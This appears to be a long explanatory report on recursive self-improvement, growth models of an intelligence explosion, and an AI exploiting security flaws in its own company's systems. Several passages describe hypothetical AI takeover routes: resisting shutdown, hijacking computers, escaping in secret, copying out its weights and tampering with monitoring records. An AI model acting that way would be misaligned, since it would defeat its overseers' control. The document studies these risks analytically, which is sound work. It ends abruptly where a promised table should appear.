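# Recursive self-improvement and how fast a capable AI could exploit its own security weaknesses

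## What the claim is and where it came from

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps develop better AI, which then contributes more to further development. The term covers both engineers using an AI model to write some of its successor's code and the hypothetical case in which AI does all of the work. Since the 1960s, people have argued that this process could be very fast. A second argument, about computer security, is that an AI good enough to build AI might also be good at breaking into computers, including the ones it runs on.

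The claim has two parts. A sufficiently capable AI could speed up its own development, and it could quickly find and exploit security flaws in the computers it runs on or can reach. Either part could be true without the other. For example, an AI that never improved itself might still break into many computers. The two parts belong in one report because each might strengthen the other. The AI could use stolen computing power to speed up its research, and that research could make it better at breaking into computers.

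### Good's argument and seed AI

The self-improvement half of the claim goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. He first presented it in talks in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note reproduced in the blog post *Good 1964*, and published it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The philosopher Toby Ord quotes the central passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argues, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" follow an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make,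 provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Most of this follows from the definition, since a machine that is better than everyone at everything is also better at designing machines. But the definition does not settle how much better each new machine would be than its designer, or how long each would take to build, and "unquestionably" is too strong without those two numbers. Suppose the first redesign makes a machine 10 per cent more capable, the next adds 5 per cent, the next 2.5, and so on. The improvements would continue forever, but no machine would be more than about 21 per cent more capable than the original. If the gains held steady or grew, there would be no such ceiling.

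Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned Good's machine into something closer to an engineering plan. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: AI*, a message to a mailing list, claims to have invented the term "seed AI" for a program that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. The program would use each gain in intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reached the limits of its hardware or could build new infrastructure for itself. Two years later, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, contrasted a slow takeoff, in which an AI passes the human level over months or years, with a hard takeoff, in which it reaches superintelligence in weeks or hours. Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff was more likely, and also argued that safety work should plan for one on principle, just as a bridge engineer plans for heavier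 lorries than will probably come.

The early dates were wrong. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed predictions, quotes Good's view that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. It also lists Yudkowsky's 2001 guess that a seed AI would "go critical" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. These misses are evidence against the forecasters' timing but much weaker evidence against recursive self-improvement itself, since nobody had built the kind of machine either of them described.

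The picture of a program editing its own source code is also dated. A modern AI model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can improve those by reading through them like source code. People now use the term "recursive self-improvement" more loosely as a result. Ord applies it to everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes an AI that builds an entirely new system as well as one that modifies itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, reserve the strong form for systems that improve their own ability to improve, and find that no deployed system has convincingly reached it. The self-improvement loops they review tend to level off, sometimes after a few rounds, and depend on tests that humans supply. But their review mostly covers programs that modify themselves.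 A company that uses this year's model to help build next year's is running a much larger loop that includes people, and that loop could speed up even if every program in the review stalled.

### Why an AI might break into computers

Nothing in Good's argument involves hacking. The link came in 2008, in two different forms.

Part of the claim concerns an AI's motives. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract them. If a system chooses the actions that best serve some goal, improving itself is nearly always worthwhile, because a better algorithm helps with the goal for the whole of the future. More energy, matter and computing time also help with nearly any goal. In a talk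 in March 2008, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Steve Omohundro gave the example of a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist being switched off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources that belonged to others, all in order to play more and better chess. It would treat barriers in the operating system as another problem to solve.

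This argument concerns what a goal-seeking system would have reason to do. It includes no estimate of how capable such a system would be or how fast it could act. It applies to a trained model only to the extent that the model chooses its actions to serve a lasting goal.

In the other form of the claim, the AI exploits security flaws as a means of improving itself. In *Hard Takeoff*, a blog post from a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008, Yudkowsky imagines an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that the changes it has already planned would take another fifty years. It finds flaws in the software that runs the internet and takes over poorly defended computers. Yudkowsky thought this might need only fairly low-grade reasoning applied to a very large amount of code. If the AI gained 10,000 times its former computing power but used it so badly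 that it worked only ten times faster, the fifty years would still shrink to five. Every later improvement would also run on 10,000 times as much hardware, making it more likely to lead to another. Yudkowsky compares this to piling up uranium until each fission causes more than one further fission, even though the atoms themselves behave as before. He also notes that the AI might get the same effect legally by renting computers.

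Hanson disagreed about the pace. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account of their debate, he expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies and each technology provides a starting point for others. Yudkowsky declined to put numbers on the fast scenario and doubted that any mathematics could predict its course.

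The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made both arguments familiar to a wider public. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. One is hacking, which the AI could use to steal hardware, money and infrastructure and to escape human control. Another is skill at improving its own intelligence, which could give it the other five. In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build a seed AI, which takes over the main work of improving itself, then prepares in secret, escaping if it needs to, and finally acts openly. The same summary quotes a reply from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who denied that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power.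 Bostrom had compared a superintelligence facing humanity to a human facing a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant facing a mouse.

### How a company builds a model

Today's loop runs through a company, and it is easier to judge with the steps in view.

Researchers begin with ideas, such as a change to the model's internal design or a better selection of training text. Engineers turn the ideas into code and test them on small models, because testing each one at full size would cost far too much. The computing power used for these tests is called experimental compute. The ideas that work go into a training run, in which thousands of chips adjust the model's weights over weeks or months. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions and use tools. Staff test the model for ability and for dangerous behaviour, and then the company deploys it by copying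 the weights onto servers that answer requests. Some of those requests come from the company's own researchers, who are already working on the next model, so the model is used in developing its successor.

AI can already do some of the work at most of these steps. For example, Ord reports that AI found better methods for adjusting weights in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the arithmetic that makes up most of training, in 2022. Ord also reports that in 2026 AI was writing code for new systems and running experiments to improve them. Zhang and colleagues describe models that generate and evaluate their own training data. Booth's *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research as a whole.

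The training run is harder to speed up, because the chips still have to do the arithmetic, however good the researchers are. Ord calls the time one cycle of self-improvement takes the generation time, and it limits how often the cycle can repeat. Suppose a cycle lasts six months, half of it research and half of it training. AI that doubled the speed of the research but not the training would cut the cycle to four and a half months, rather than three. It might also produce a better model each cycle, and the equations that economists and others have written for self-improvement differ largely in how they handle such gains.

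We can therefore infer little about how strong the loop is from the fact that AI takes part in it. Yudkowsky made this point about computer chips in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. Engineers design new chips on computers, so one could say that chips already improve themselves. But Yudkowsky did not know how much slower the engineers would have been with computers ten years older, or how much faster with computers from ten years ahead. People can try to measure the same effect for AI researchers by comparing how fast they work with and without their AI.

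### Vulnerabilities, exploits and "its own" weaknesses

The security half of the claim uses the terms "vulnerability" and "exploit". A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that could let someone do what they are not allowed to do. For example, if a mistake in the software of a hotel's electronic locks means that an expired key card sometimes still opens a bedroom door, that mistake is a vulnerability. A guest who notices it has found the vulnerability. A thief who has worked out how to use it to get into a chosen room reliably has an exploit. Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are separate steps, and someone may manage one without the other.

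Until the lock maker learns of the mistake, no repair exists, and the vulnerability is a zero-day. Once the company knows, it can issue a patch, a corrected version of the software. Each door remains vulnerable until someone at the hotel installs the patch on it, and in the meantime thieves can learn from the announcement that there is a flaw to look for.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. AI companies run models in sandboxes during training and testing for this reason. But a sandbox still has connections to the outside, and these may have the same security weaknesses as the systems it is meant to protect.

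An AI's "own" security weaknesses are flaws in the systems that hold the model: the software that runs it, the sandbox around it, the accounts and passwords that give access to it, and the machines and networks of the data centre. These systems belong to the company or its suppliers. The phrase does not cover flaws in other people's systems, such as a hospital's records or a stranger's laptop. It also does not cover defects in the model's reasoning, although Omohundro uses "vulnerability" for inconsistent preferences that leave a system open to losing bets.

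Much of the skill needed to attack outside systems carries over to attacking an AI company's own, since AI companies run a good deal of the same software as everyone else. By exploiting a flaw in its own company's systems, a model might copy out its weights, take compute meant for experiments, or tamper with the records staff use to monitor it. Breaking into outside systems might gain it scattered computers and perhaps money. The odds of success also differ, because an AI company has reason to guard its systems better than most organisations do, but a model there starts on the inside, often with permission to run code. Success against outside targets is therefore only indirect evidence of how well a model would do against the company's own systems.

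### Two speeds

"How fast" can refer to how quickly AI capability grows or to how long a single intrusion takes. People ordinarily measure capability growth over months to years because new models take that long to build and release. An intrusion takes hours to weeks, from the first look at a target to control of it.

Confusing how fast an AI's capability grows with how fast it can break into computers leads to errors about both. If a model broke into a network in an afternoon, that would show it was skilled, but not that its successor would arrive any sooner. Slow growth in capability also doesn't protect against a quick intrusion. A company might finish a model in January and leave it unchanged until June, and if the model could break into a computer in January, it could do so on any day in between. Yudkowsky's two sets of figures also concern these different speeds. The weeks or hours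 in *Creating Friendly AI* are a guess about growth. *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI spreading onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, which is a guess about acquiring computers and bears on growth only if the AI can use them well.

### What joins the two parts

For self-improvement and intrusion to feed each other, three further things have to be true:

1. Self-improvement raises hacking skill.
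2. Intrusion yields resources that speed up further improvement.
3. Defenders respond too slowly to stop it.

Each is an empirical question, and each has a matter of degree in it.

An AI that is better at AI research is plausibly also better at hacking, because both jobs consist largely of reading and writing code. But this is not guaranteed, since Bostrom himself allowed that AI systems might have very different skill profiles, and a research gain that came from cheaper training might not improve a model's ability to break into systems at all. Researchers can check whether hacking ability is improving by giving successive models the same security tasks.

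The value of stolen resources is less obvious than Yudkowsky's fifty-year example suggests. He concedes in *Hard Takeoff* that with a poor enough algorithm, several orders of magnitude more computing power would produce only a linear gain. The kind of computer also matters, because a training run needs its chips to exchange data constantly at high speed, which ten thousand hijacked machines in separate buildings cannot do. They might be better suited to running many copies of an existing model, if their chips have enough memory to hold it. Taking over part of an AI company's data centre would be far more useful, but probably much harder to hide.

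In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) doubted that keeping an AI off the internet would work for long, because it would pit human intelligence against superhuman intelligence. They added that even if one team managed it, a less cautious team would probably soon build one too. The first reason assumes that the AI is already much more intelligent than the defenders. Before that point, the defenders have AI of similar strength, which they can use to look for flaws in their own systems and write patches. They also control the power supply. But an attacker needs only one unpatched computer, so the defenders have to patch them all.

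## Growth models of self-improvement

Good's argument didn't specify how much better each machine is than its designer or how long each one takes to build. Philosophers have mostly argued about the size of the improvement, and economists have modeled it with equations. Build time has received less attention, although it determines whether growth could, even in theory, become infinite in a finite time.

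### Chalmers and Thorstad

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) breaks Good's reasoning into premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step is wrong. He argues that there will be AI as intelligent as an average human, that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after, and that superintelligence will follow soon after that. By superintelligence he means AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", which include wars, shortages of resources, and a decision by people or machines not to build the next machine.

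Suppose a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers and can design a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. If every later machine can do the same, the forty-ninth will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designers. Most of the dispute is about whether the gains would continue at this rate. Chalmers calls the underlying assumption the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He concedes that it might fail, for instance if each gain were smaller than the last.

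Some critics deny that intelligence is a single thing. Chalmers answers that the argument for an intelligence explosion works for any skill that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. Other abilities would rise only to the extent that they correlate with that skill. We would therefore need separate evidence to know whether an explosion in programming ability would also be an explosion in hacking ability.

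The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), pointed out that the argument stipulates a minimum size for each increase, so a shrinking series does not refute its logic. That is correct, but the argument still needs evidence that increases of that size will continue, and Chalmers's original article offers little. In that article, he observes that small differences in design ability among humans seem to have large effects, and compares Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing important. He adds that even if returns did diminish, a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects.

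*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) makes two sound criticisms of the Turing comparison. First, the comparison relies on one moment at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so it is weak evidence about what happens after many rounds of improvement. Second, it conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

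David Thorstad, also a philosopher, argues more broadly that nobody has properly supported the growth assumption. He attacks the strong hypothesis that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the average human's by orders of magnitude. He thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually good evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow down instead.

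Ideas get harder to find, because researchers pick the easy ones first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive, and the industry kept up its pace only by spending far more. Bottlenecks also limit growth. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Physical limits apply too, since the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Thorstad also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

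Thorstad also warns against assuming that past growth will continue. A well-known model from 1960 implied that world population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing as it had. In 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad says Bostrom made a similar mistake when he argued that AI would become easier to improve as it became more intelligent. Bostrom reasoned that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, but the effort had not been constant.

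Defenders have reasonable answers to some of these objections. Chalmers's argument needs the proportionality thesis to hold only until AI reaches superintelligence, so a physical limit matters only if it would stop progress before then. The evidence from chess is also weaker than it looks. Players' strength is usually measured in Elo points, and Ord notes that the Elo scale is logarithmic, so a fixed gain in points multiplies a player's odds of winning by a fixed factor. A program that gains Elo points at a steady rate is therefore improving linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds of winning, and both are natural measures of strength.

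The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* says falling research productivity would seem to severely undercut forecasts of explosive growth. It also reports a reply from the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who accept that returns to research diminish but argue that growth can still accelerate if they diminish slowly enough.

### The standard equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe how research by people raises a country's technology. Economists call it a semi-endogenous growth model, and Ord sets out how researchers have adapted it to AI. In the AI version, A stands for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. If A doubles, the same result takes half the computing power. L stands for the amount of research labour. The equation is:

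growth of A per unit of time = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) represents ideas getting harder to find. When β is above zero, a team of fixed size raises A by a smaller percentage each year, whereas the percentage would stay the same if β were zero.

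So far nothing explodes, because L grows only as fast as companies can hire. The picture changes if AI does all the research. The amount of AI labour then depends on how much computing power there is, C, and how efficiently the AI uses it. Twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives:

growth of A per unit of time = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

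If computing power stays constant, how A grows depends on the growth exponent, 1 + λ − β, which is the power to which A is raised. When the exponent equals 1, A grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. When it is above 1, the percentage rises as A rises. When it is below 1, the percentage falls as A rises, but A never stops growing.

The growth exponent is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, which means λ/β is above 1. Dividing the first equation by A shows that A's percentage growth is proportional to L^λ / A^β. For that growth to hold steady as research effort increases, L^λ and A^β have to rise in proportion, so A has to double λ/β times for each doubling of effort. The ratio λ/β is therefore the returns to research effort. Once AI does the research, every doubling of A also doubles the effort. If a doubling of effort produces more than one further doubling of A, each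 doubling comes sooner than the last.

Progress can therefore accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as it does with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, where the returns are 1.5. Thorstad's figures for drugs and chips are good evidence that β is above zero, but the question is whether β is larger than λ. His chip figures suggest that it is smaller. Chip capacity doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort increased eighteenfold, which is only about four doublings. The returns were therefore about 5. No feedback loop formed because the chips did not design their own successors, but diminishing returns would not have prevented one.

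Such a loop may have operated among humans. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. Better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Better technology stopped leading to faster population growth when people in richer countries began having fewer children, which is why the population forecast for 2026 failed. AI could restore the loop, since a company can use an efficiency gain directly to run more copies.

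The equation describes efficiency, so strictly it models a growing workforce of equally able researchers rather than growing intelligence. Ord therefore treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AI workforce could also spend its time on becoming more intelligent. The notation can also mislead, because Ord uses r for the growth exponent, while the research organisation Forethought uses it for the returns to research effort. The two quantities pass 1 at the same point but differ elsewhere. Forethought's central assumptions give an r of 1.2 in its own sense and only 1.05 in Ord's.

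Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive the same threshold more generally in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask by what percentage the rate of algorithmic improvement rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. The direct effect is usually below 1 per cent because ideas get harder to find. There is also an indirect effect, because greater efficiency makes the AI models more capable, and more capable models make more discoveries. If the two effects add up to more than 1 per cent, progress speeds up even with no growth in human labour or computing power.

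Suppose the direct effect is 0.5, 1 per cent more efficiency makes models 0.5 per cent more capable, and 1 per cent more capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.8 per cent. The effect through the AI is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The total is 0.9, so progress slows down even if no human is involved. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that Good's "unquestionably" does not follow, because automating all of AI research does not guarantee acceleration. They think the present loop is below the threshold but getting stronger. They also expect the effects to change over time, as a shortage of data, human judgement or experimental compute holds back the rest of the process.

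### A worked example

Suppose the first doubling of A takes 6 months. Each time A doubles, its percentage growth rate is multiplied by 2^(growth exponent − 1). With an exponent of 1.2, that factor is 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before. The doublings take 6, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0 months and so on. This infinite series adds up to 6 / (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months, by which time A would have doubled infinitely many times.

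With an exponent of 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so if the first takes 6 months, the next three take 6.9, 7.9 and 9.1 months. A can still reach any level, but the total time grows without limit as the doublings continue.

| Growth exponent | Length of the tenth doubling | Time until A is 32 times higher | Time until A is about 1,000 times higher | Time until A is about 1,000,000 times higher |
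|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 21 months | 40 months | 10 years | 50 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 30 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.7 months | 23 months | 35 months | 43 months |

Mathematicians call a point like the one at 46 months a singularity. Chalmers uses the word more loosely, for any intelligence explosion of Good's kind. Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes a real quantity would become infinite on that date. The usual view is that the equation might describe much of the rise well, but that some factor it leaves out would become dominant before then.

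### Generation time

The equation treats progress as continuous, as if every gain in efficiency took effect immediately, but an improvement to the training method helps with further research only after someone has trained a model with it. Ord therefore rewrites the model in discrete steps. Each pass through the loop adds to A and takes a certain amount of time, called the generation time.

This small change removes the singularity from most cases. If each trip takes at least a month, only finitely many fit into any finite period, and a finite number of finite gains cannot add up to infinity. In the worked example with an exponent of 1.2, A has doubled about 28 times when one month remains. Infinitely many more doublings would have to happen in that last month, but there is time for only one more trip.

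Ord proves a theorem stating what a singularity would require. A reaches infinity by a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition.
2. A rises above every finite level if the trips continue forever. This is the boundlessness condition.

Generation times of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet the Zeno condition because they add up to 2 years, but times of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on fail it because their sum grows without limit. A loop that easily meets one condition still has no singularity if it fails the other. Ord describes a loop that improves extremely fast, with each trip multiplying A by 2^A, but has no singularity because its generation times shrink only as 1, 1/2, 1/3. If the times shrink very slightly faster, there is a singularity even when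 each trip adds only a small and diminishing amount to A.

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985 that meets both conditions. Chips had been doubling in speed about every two years. Suppose AI running on those chips takes over designing them. The first doubling takes 2 years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year, the one after that takes half a year, and infinitely many doublings fit into 4 years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and notes that it could happen without any increase in intelligence. Ord points out that the example omits the increasing labour and money each doubling has needed, the physical limits of chips, and the limit on how fast anyone can manufacture a new generation of them.

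Other loops face similar limits. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades, and a better method for a model's main training run takes months to design and use. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software that connects it to its tools. But these loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better, and Ord expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes.

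If generation times have a minimum, growth never reaches infinity, but it can still be faster than any exponential as long as each generation multiplies A by more than the last. The continuous equation cannot produce this kind of growth, because every exponent above 1 leads to a singularity, and more general continuous models allow it only in a narrow range of cases. With a minimum generation time, it is the normal result of rising gains, which is why Ord calls very fast growth without a singularity the default.

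Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. Progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall towards machine speeds and growth accelerates. Once generation times can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, then levels off as AI approaches some ceiling. Progress could be fast even if the speed-up never increased, since AI that made research ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress at the human rate every year.

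The time needed for testing also limits how much extra intelligence can speed up research. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models research as a search through ideas, only some of which work. A more intelligent researcher is more likely to pick a good idea to test, but the test takes just as long. Suppose one idea in ten is good. A researcher who identifies a good one 10 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses at random will succeed in 19 per cent of tests. One who identifies a good one 90 per cent of the time will succeed in 91 per cent, and so makes progress 4.8 times as fast. This advantage approaches but never exceeds 9 times as good ideas become rarer.

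In Hendrik Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed about 95 times as long to finish when tests took 100 times as long. This bottleneck is probably weaker in AI research than in laboratory science, as Luuk says of purely digital work. An AI researcher might also learn the same thing from a smaller, quicker experiment, which the model does not allow.

### Forethought's simulations

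Equations with a singularity give no realistic answer to how much faster progress would become, since their answer is infinity. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which Ord credits to Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, adds a ceiling to the standard equation and runs the result many times on a computer. The simulations start when AI takes over all the research at an AI company. They track only software, which here means every source of AI progress other than more computing power. Forethought made these assumptions in every run:

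- AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast.
- The company's computing power stays constant, including the part it uses for experiments.
- Nobody pauses the work to understand it, check its safety or assess legal risks.
- Before the takeover, software was doubling every three months and was responsible for half of all AI progress.
- A doubling of effective computing power (actual computing power times the efficiency of the software) keeps improving AI by as much as it has in recent years.
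- Returns to research effort fall steadily as software improves, and reach zero at the ceiling.

Four other quantities were too uncertain to fix, so each run drew them at random from a range.

| Quantity | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress when AI takes over | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
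| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Number of times the pace doubles if the number of AI researchers doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Each run then proceeds one doubling at a time. The computer adds the length of the current doubling to the elapsed time, calculates the length of the next doubling from the current returns, and then lowers the returns a little.

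In about 60 per cent of runs of Forethought's model, at least three years of AI progress at recent rates fitted into one year, and in about 20 per cent, at least ten years did. At least three years of progress fitted into four months in about 40 per cent of runs, and at least ten years in about 10 per cent. Three years is about the time between GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the first version of ChatGPT. Forethought concludes that AI progress could easily be more than 3 times as fast as it has been for a whole year, could possibly be more than 10 times as fast, and will not be 30 times as fast without a major new paradigm.

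The three-year result depends more on the assumed initial speed-up than on the feedback loop. Software accounts for half of progress, so a sixfold software speed-up would produce three years of overall progress in one, even if the pace never rose after that. The chance of drawing a speed-up of six or more from Forethought's range is about 60 per cent, almost exactly the share of runs that reached three years of progress in one. The range is partly a judgement. A simple economic formula gave a speed-up of 15, and answers from a handful of AI researchers implied 10 or 28, depending on how the question was worded. Forethought chose a lower median of 8 to be cautious.

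The loop matters much more for achieving ten years of progress in one year. At the median, returns begin at 1.2 and drop below 1 when software is only a sixth of the way to the ceiling, so progress accelerates briefly and then slows. The runs that reach ten years generally need higher returns and a ceiling that is far enough away.

The conclusion about 30 times faster follows directly from the ceiling, because no run had more than 16 years of progress available to fit into one year. Forethought based its range for the ceiling on two estimates of learning efficiency. It expects the AI to need between 100 and a million times as much computation for training as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning, and it guesses that the best possible learner would be 10,000 to 10 billion times as efficient as the brain. Forethought calls the uncertainty about the ceiling massive.

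The fixed assumptions bias the results in both directions. Companies would probably keep adding computing power, which would speed up progress, but safety checks would slow it down, and weaker AI systems might already have found the easiest improvements before full automation. Forethought tested this last possibility in a version where AI takes over the research gradually. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32 per cent, probably because that version also assumed higher returns and a more distant ceiling. The equation also assumes that extra AI researchers can partly make up for a shortage of experimental compute, which other economists dispute.

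Ord's point about generation time applies here. At the median speed-up, software doubles every 11 days at the start, while a large training run can take months. Forethought tried a version in which the AI uses some of its gains to shorten training, so that training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles. The results hardly changed. This version assumes that training can always be shortened further, but Ord expects training time to reach a minimum. A minimum of a few days would make little difference, because the simulated explosions are limited anyway, but one of several months would matter a great deal unless most of the progress came from improvements that don't require training a new model.

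### What a model can and cannot show

A growth model can show what follows from a set of assumptions, which is useful when intuition gets it wrong. For example, it can show that progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, and that full automation does not guarantee acceleration. But the values of λ and β have to come from outside the model, and small differences in them can determine whether growth reaches a singularity or slows down forever. With Forethought's median figures, the growth exponent starts at 1.05, just above the threshold of 1 that separates these outcomes. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the second takes 5.8 months at that exponent and 6.2 months at 0.95. Nobody measures AI progress precisely enough to notice that difference of less than two weeks.

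Better measurements would be of limited help, because they describe the present, and whether growth has a singularity depends on its whole future path. Growth that is slow now can become much faster later, or the reverse. Thorstad objected that Chalmers's example came from a single moment in the history of computing, and Ord shows mathematically that this problem is general. Even clear acceleration would not prove that a singularity is coming. If A grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the pattern continued, the standard equation would suggest a singularity, but there would not be one. Ord still counts returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as some evidence against.

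The choice of what to measure can also mislead. Researchers often track an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human takes. Ord notes that the time horizon could in principle become infinite if a model stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test. The model might still be worse than a person at learning from a few examples or coming up with original ideas.

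Generation time is easier to measure than intelligence, because a company knows how long its training runs take. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report it for both the main training run and the later training in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. If those times fell quickly from one model to the next, outsiders would have a sign that the self-improvement loop was speeding up, even without an agreed measure of intelligence.

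## Estimates from past AI progress

The growth models leave open the value of the returns to research effort, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. Researchers usually estimate it from the record of recent years, by dividing one growth rate by another:

returns to research effort = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Both rates are logarithmic, so the calculation counts doublings, as with Thorstad's chip figures. The formula is exact only when efficiency grows by the same percentage every year. Cunningham and colleagues think past growth was steady enough to use it, but they do not expect it to hold if self-improvement speeds up growth.

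### How fast efficiency has grown

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they estimate how much models should have improved from extra training compute alone and attribute the remaining improvement to algorithms. Economists measure a country's productivity by the same kind of subtraction. In both cases, the result also includes the effects of anything the researchers failed to count.

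Cunningham and colleagues collect the main estimates. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated the gain at 3 times a year for pretraining, the main training run, in which a model learns to predict text. For all stages of training together, a 2025 estimate by Parker Whitfill and colleagues was 3.5 times a year, and a 2026 estimate by Ho was 10 times a year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found only 1.5 times a year for small pretraining runs and 2.5 times for the largest. As a cruder check, the time it takes to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year.

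The same discussions sometimes cite a larger number from Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought*, which found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 per year since 2023. That number does not belong in the formula because it measures the price of using a model, which also falls when chips get cheaper.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model design and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models using different combinations of the two. Better text made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. These gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, an improvement of 1.9 times a year. The largest training runs in the study used roughly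 a millionth of the computation used to train a leading model. Patel and Han suspect that text quality matters less for big models, and that design work mainly helped by making big training runs possible.

If most of the progress does come from data, the implications for self-improvement are unclear. Filtering the same internet more carefully can yield only limited gains. But Patel and Han cite AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could be good at choosing training text, since they can try a selection and see whether the model improves.

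### How fast research effort has grown

Research effort combines people, experimental compute, and inference, which here means the computing power that runs AI models as research assistants. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of these inputs, weighting each by its share of spending. They reason that a company trying to get the most from its budget will spend more on the inputs that make the most difference.

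The staff of leading AI companies has grown by a factor of 2 to 3 each year, and the world's stock of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on inference for research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that overall research effort has tripled each year.

The table shows how much the answer depends on these choices.

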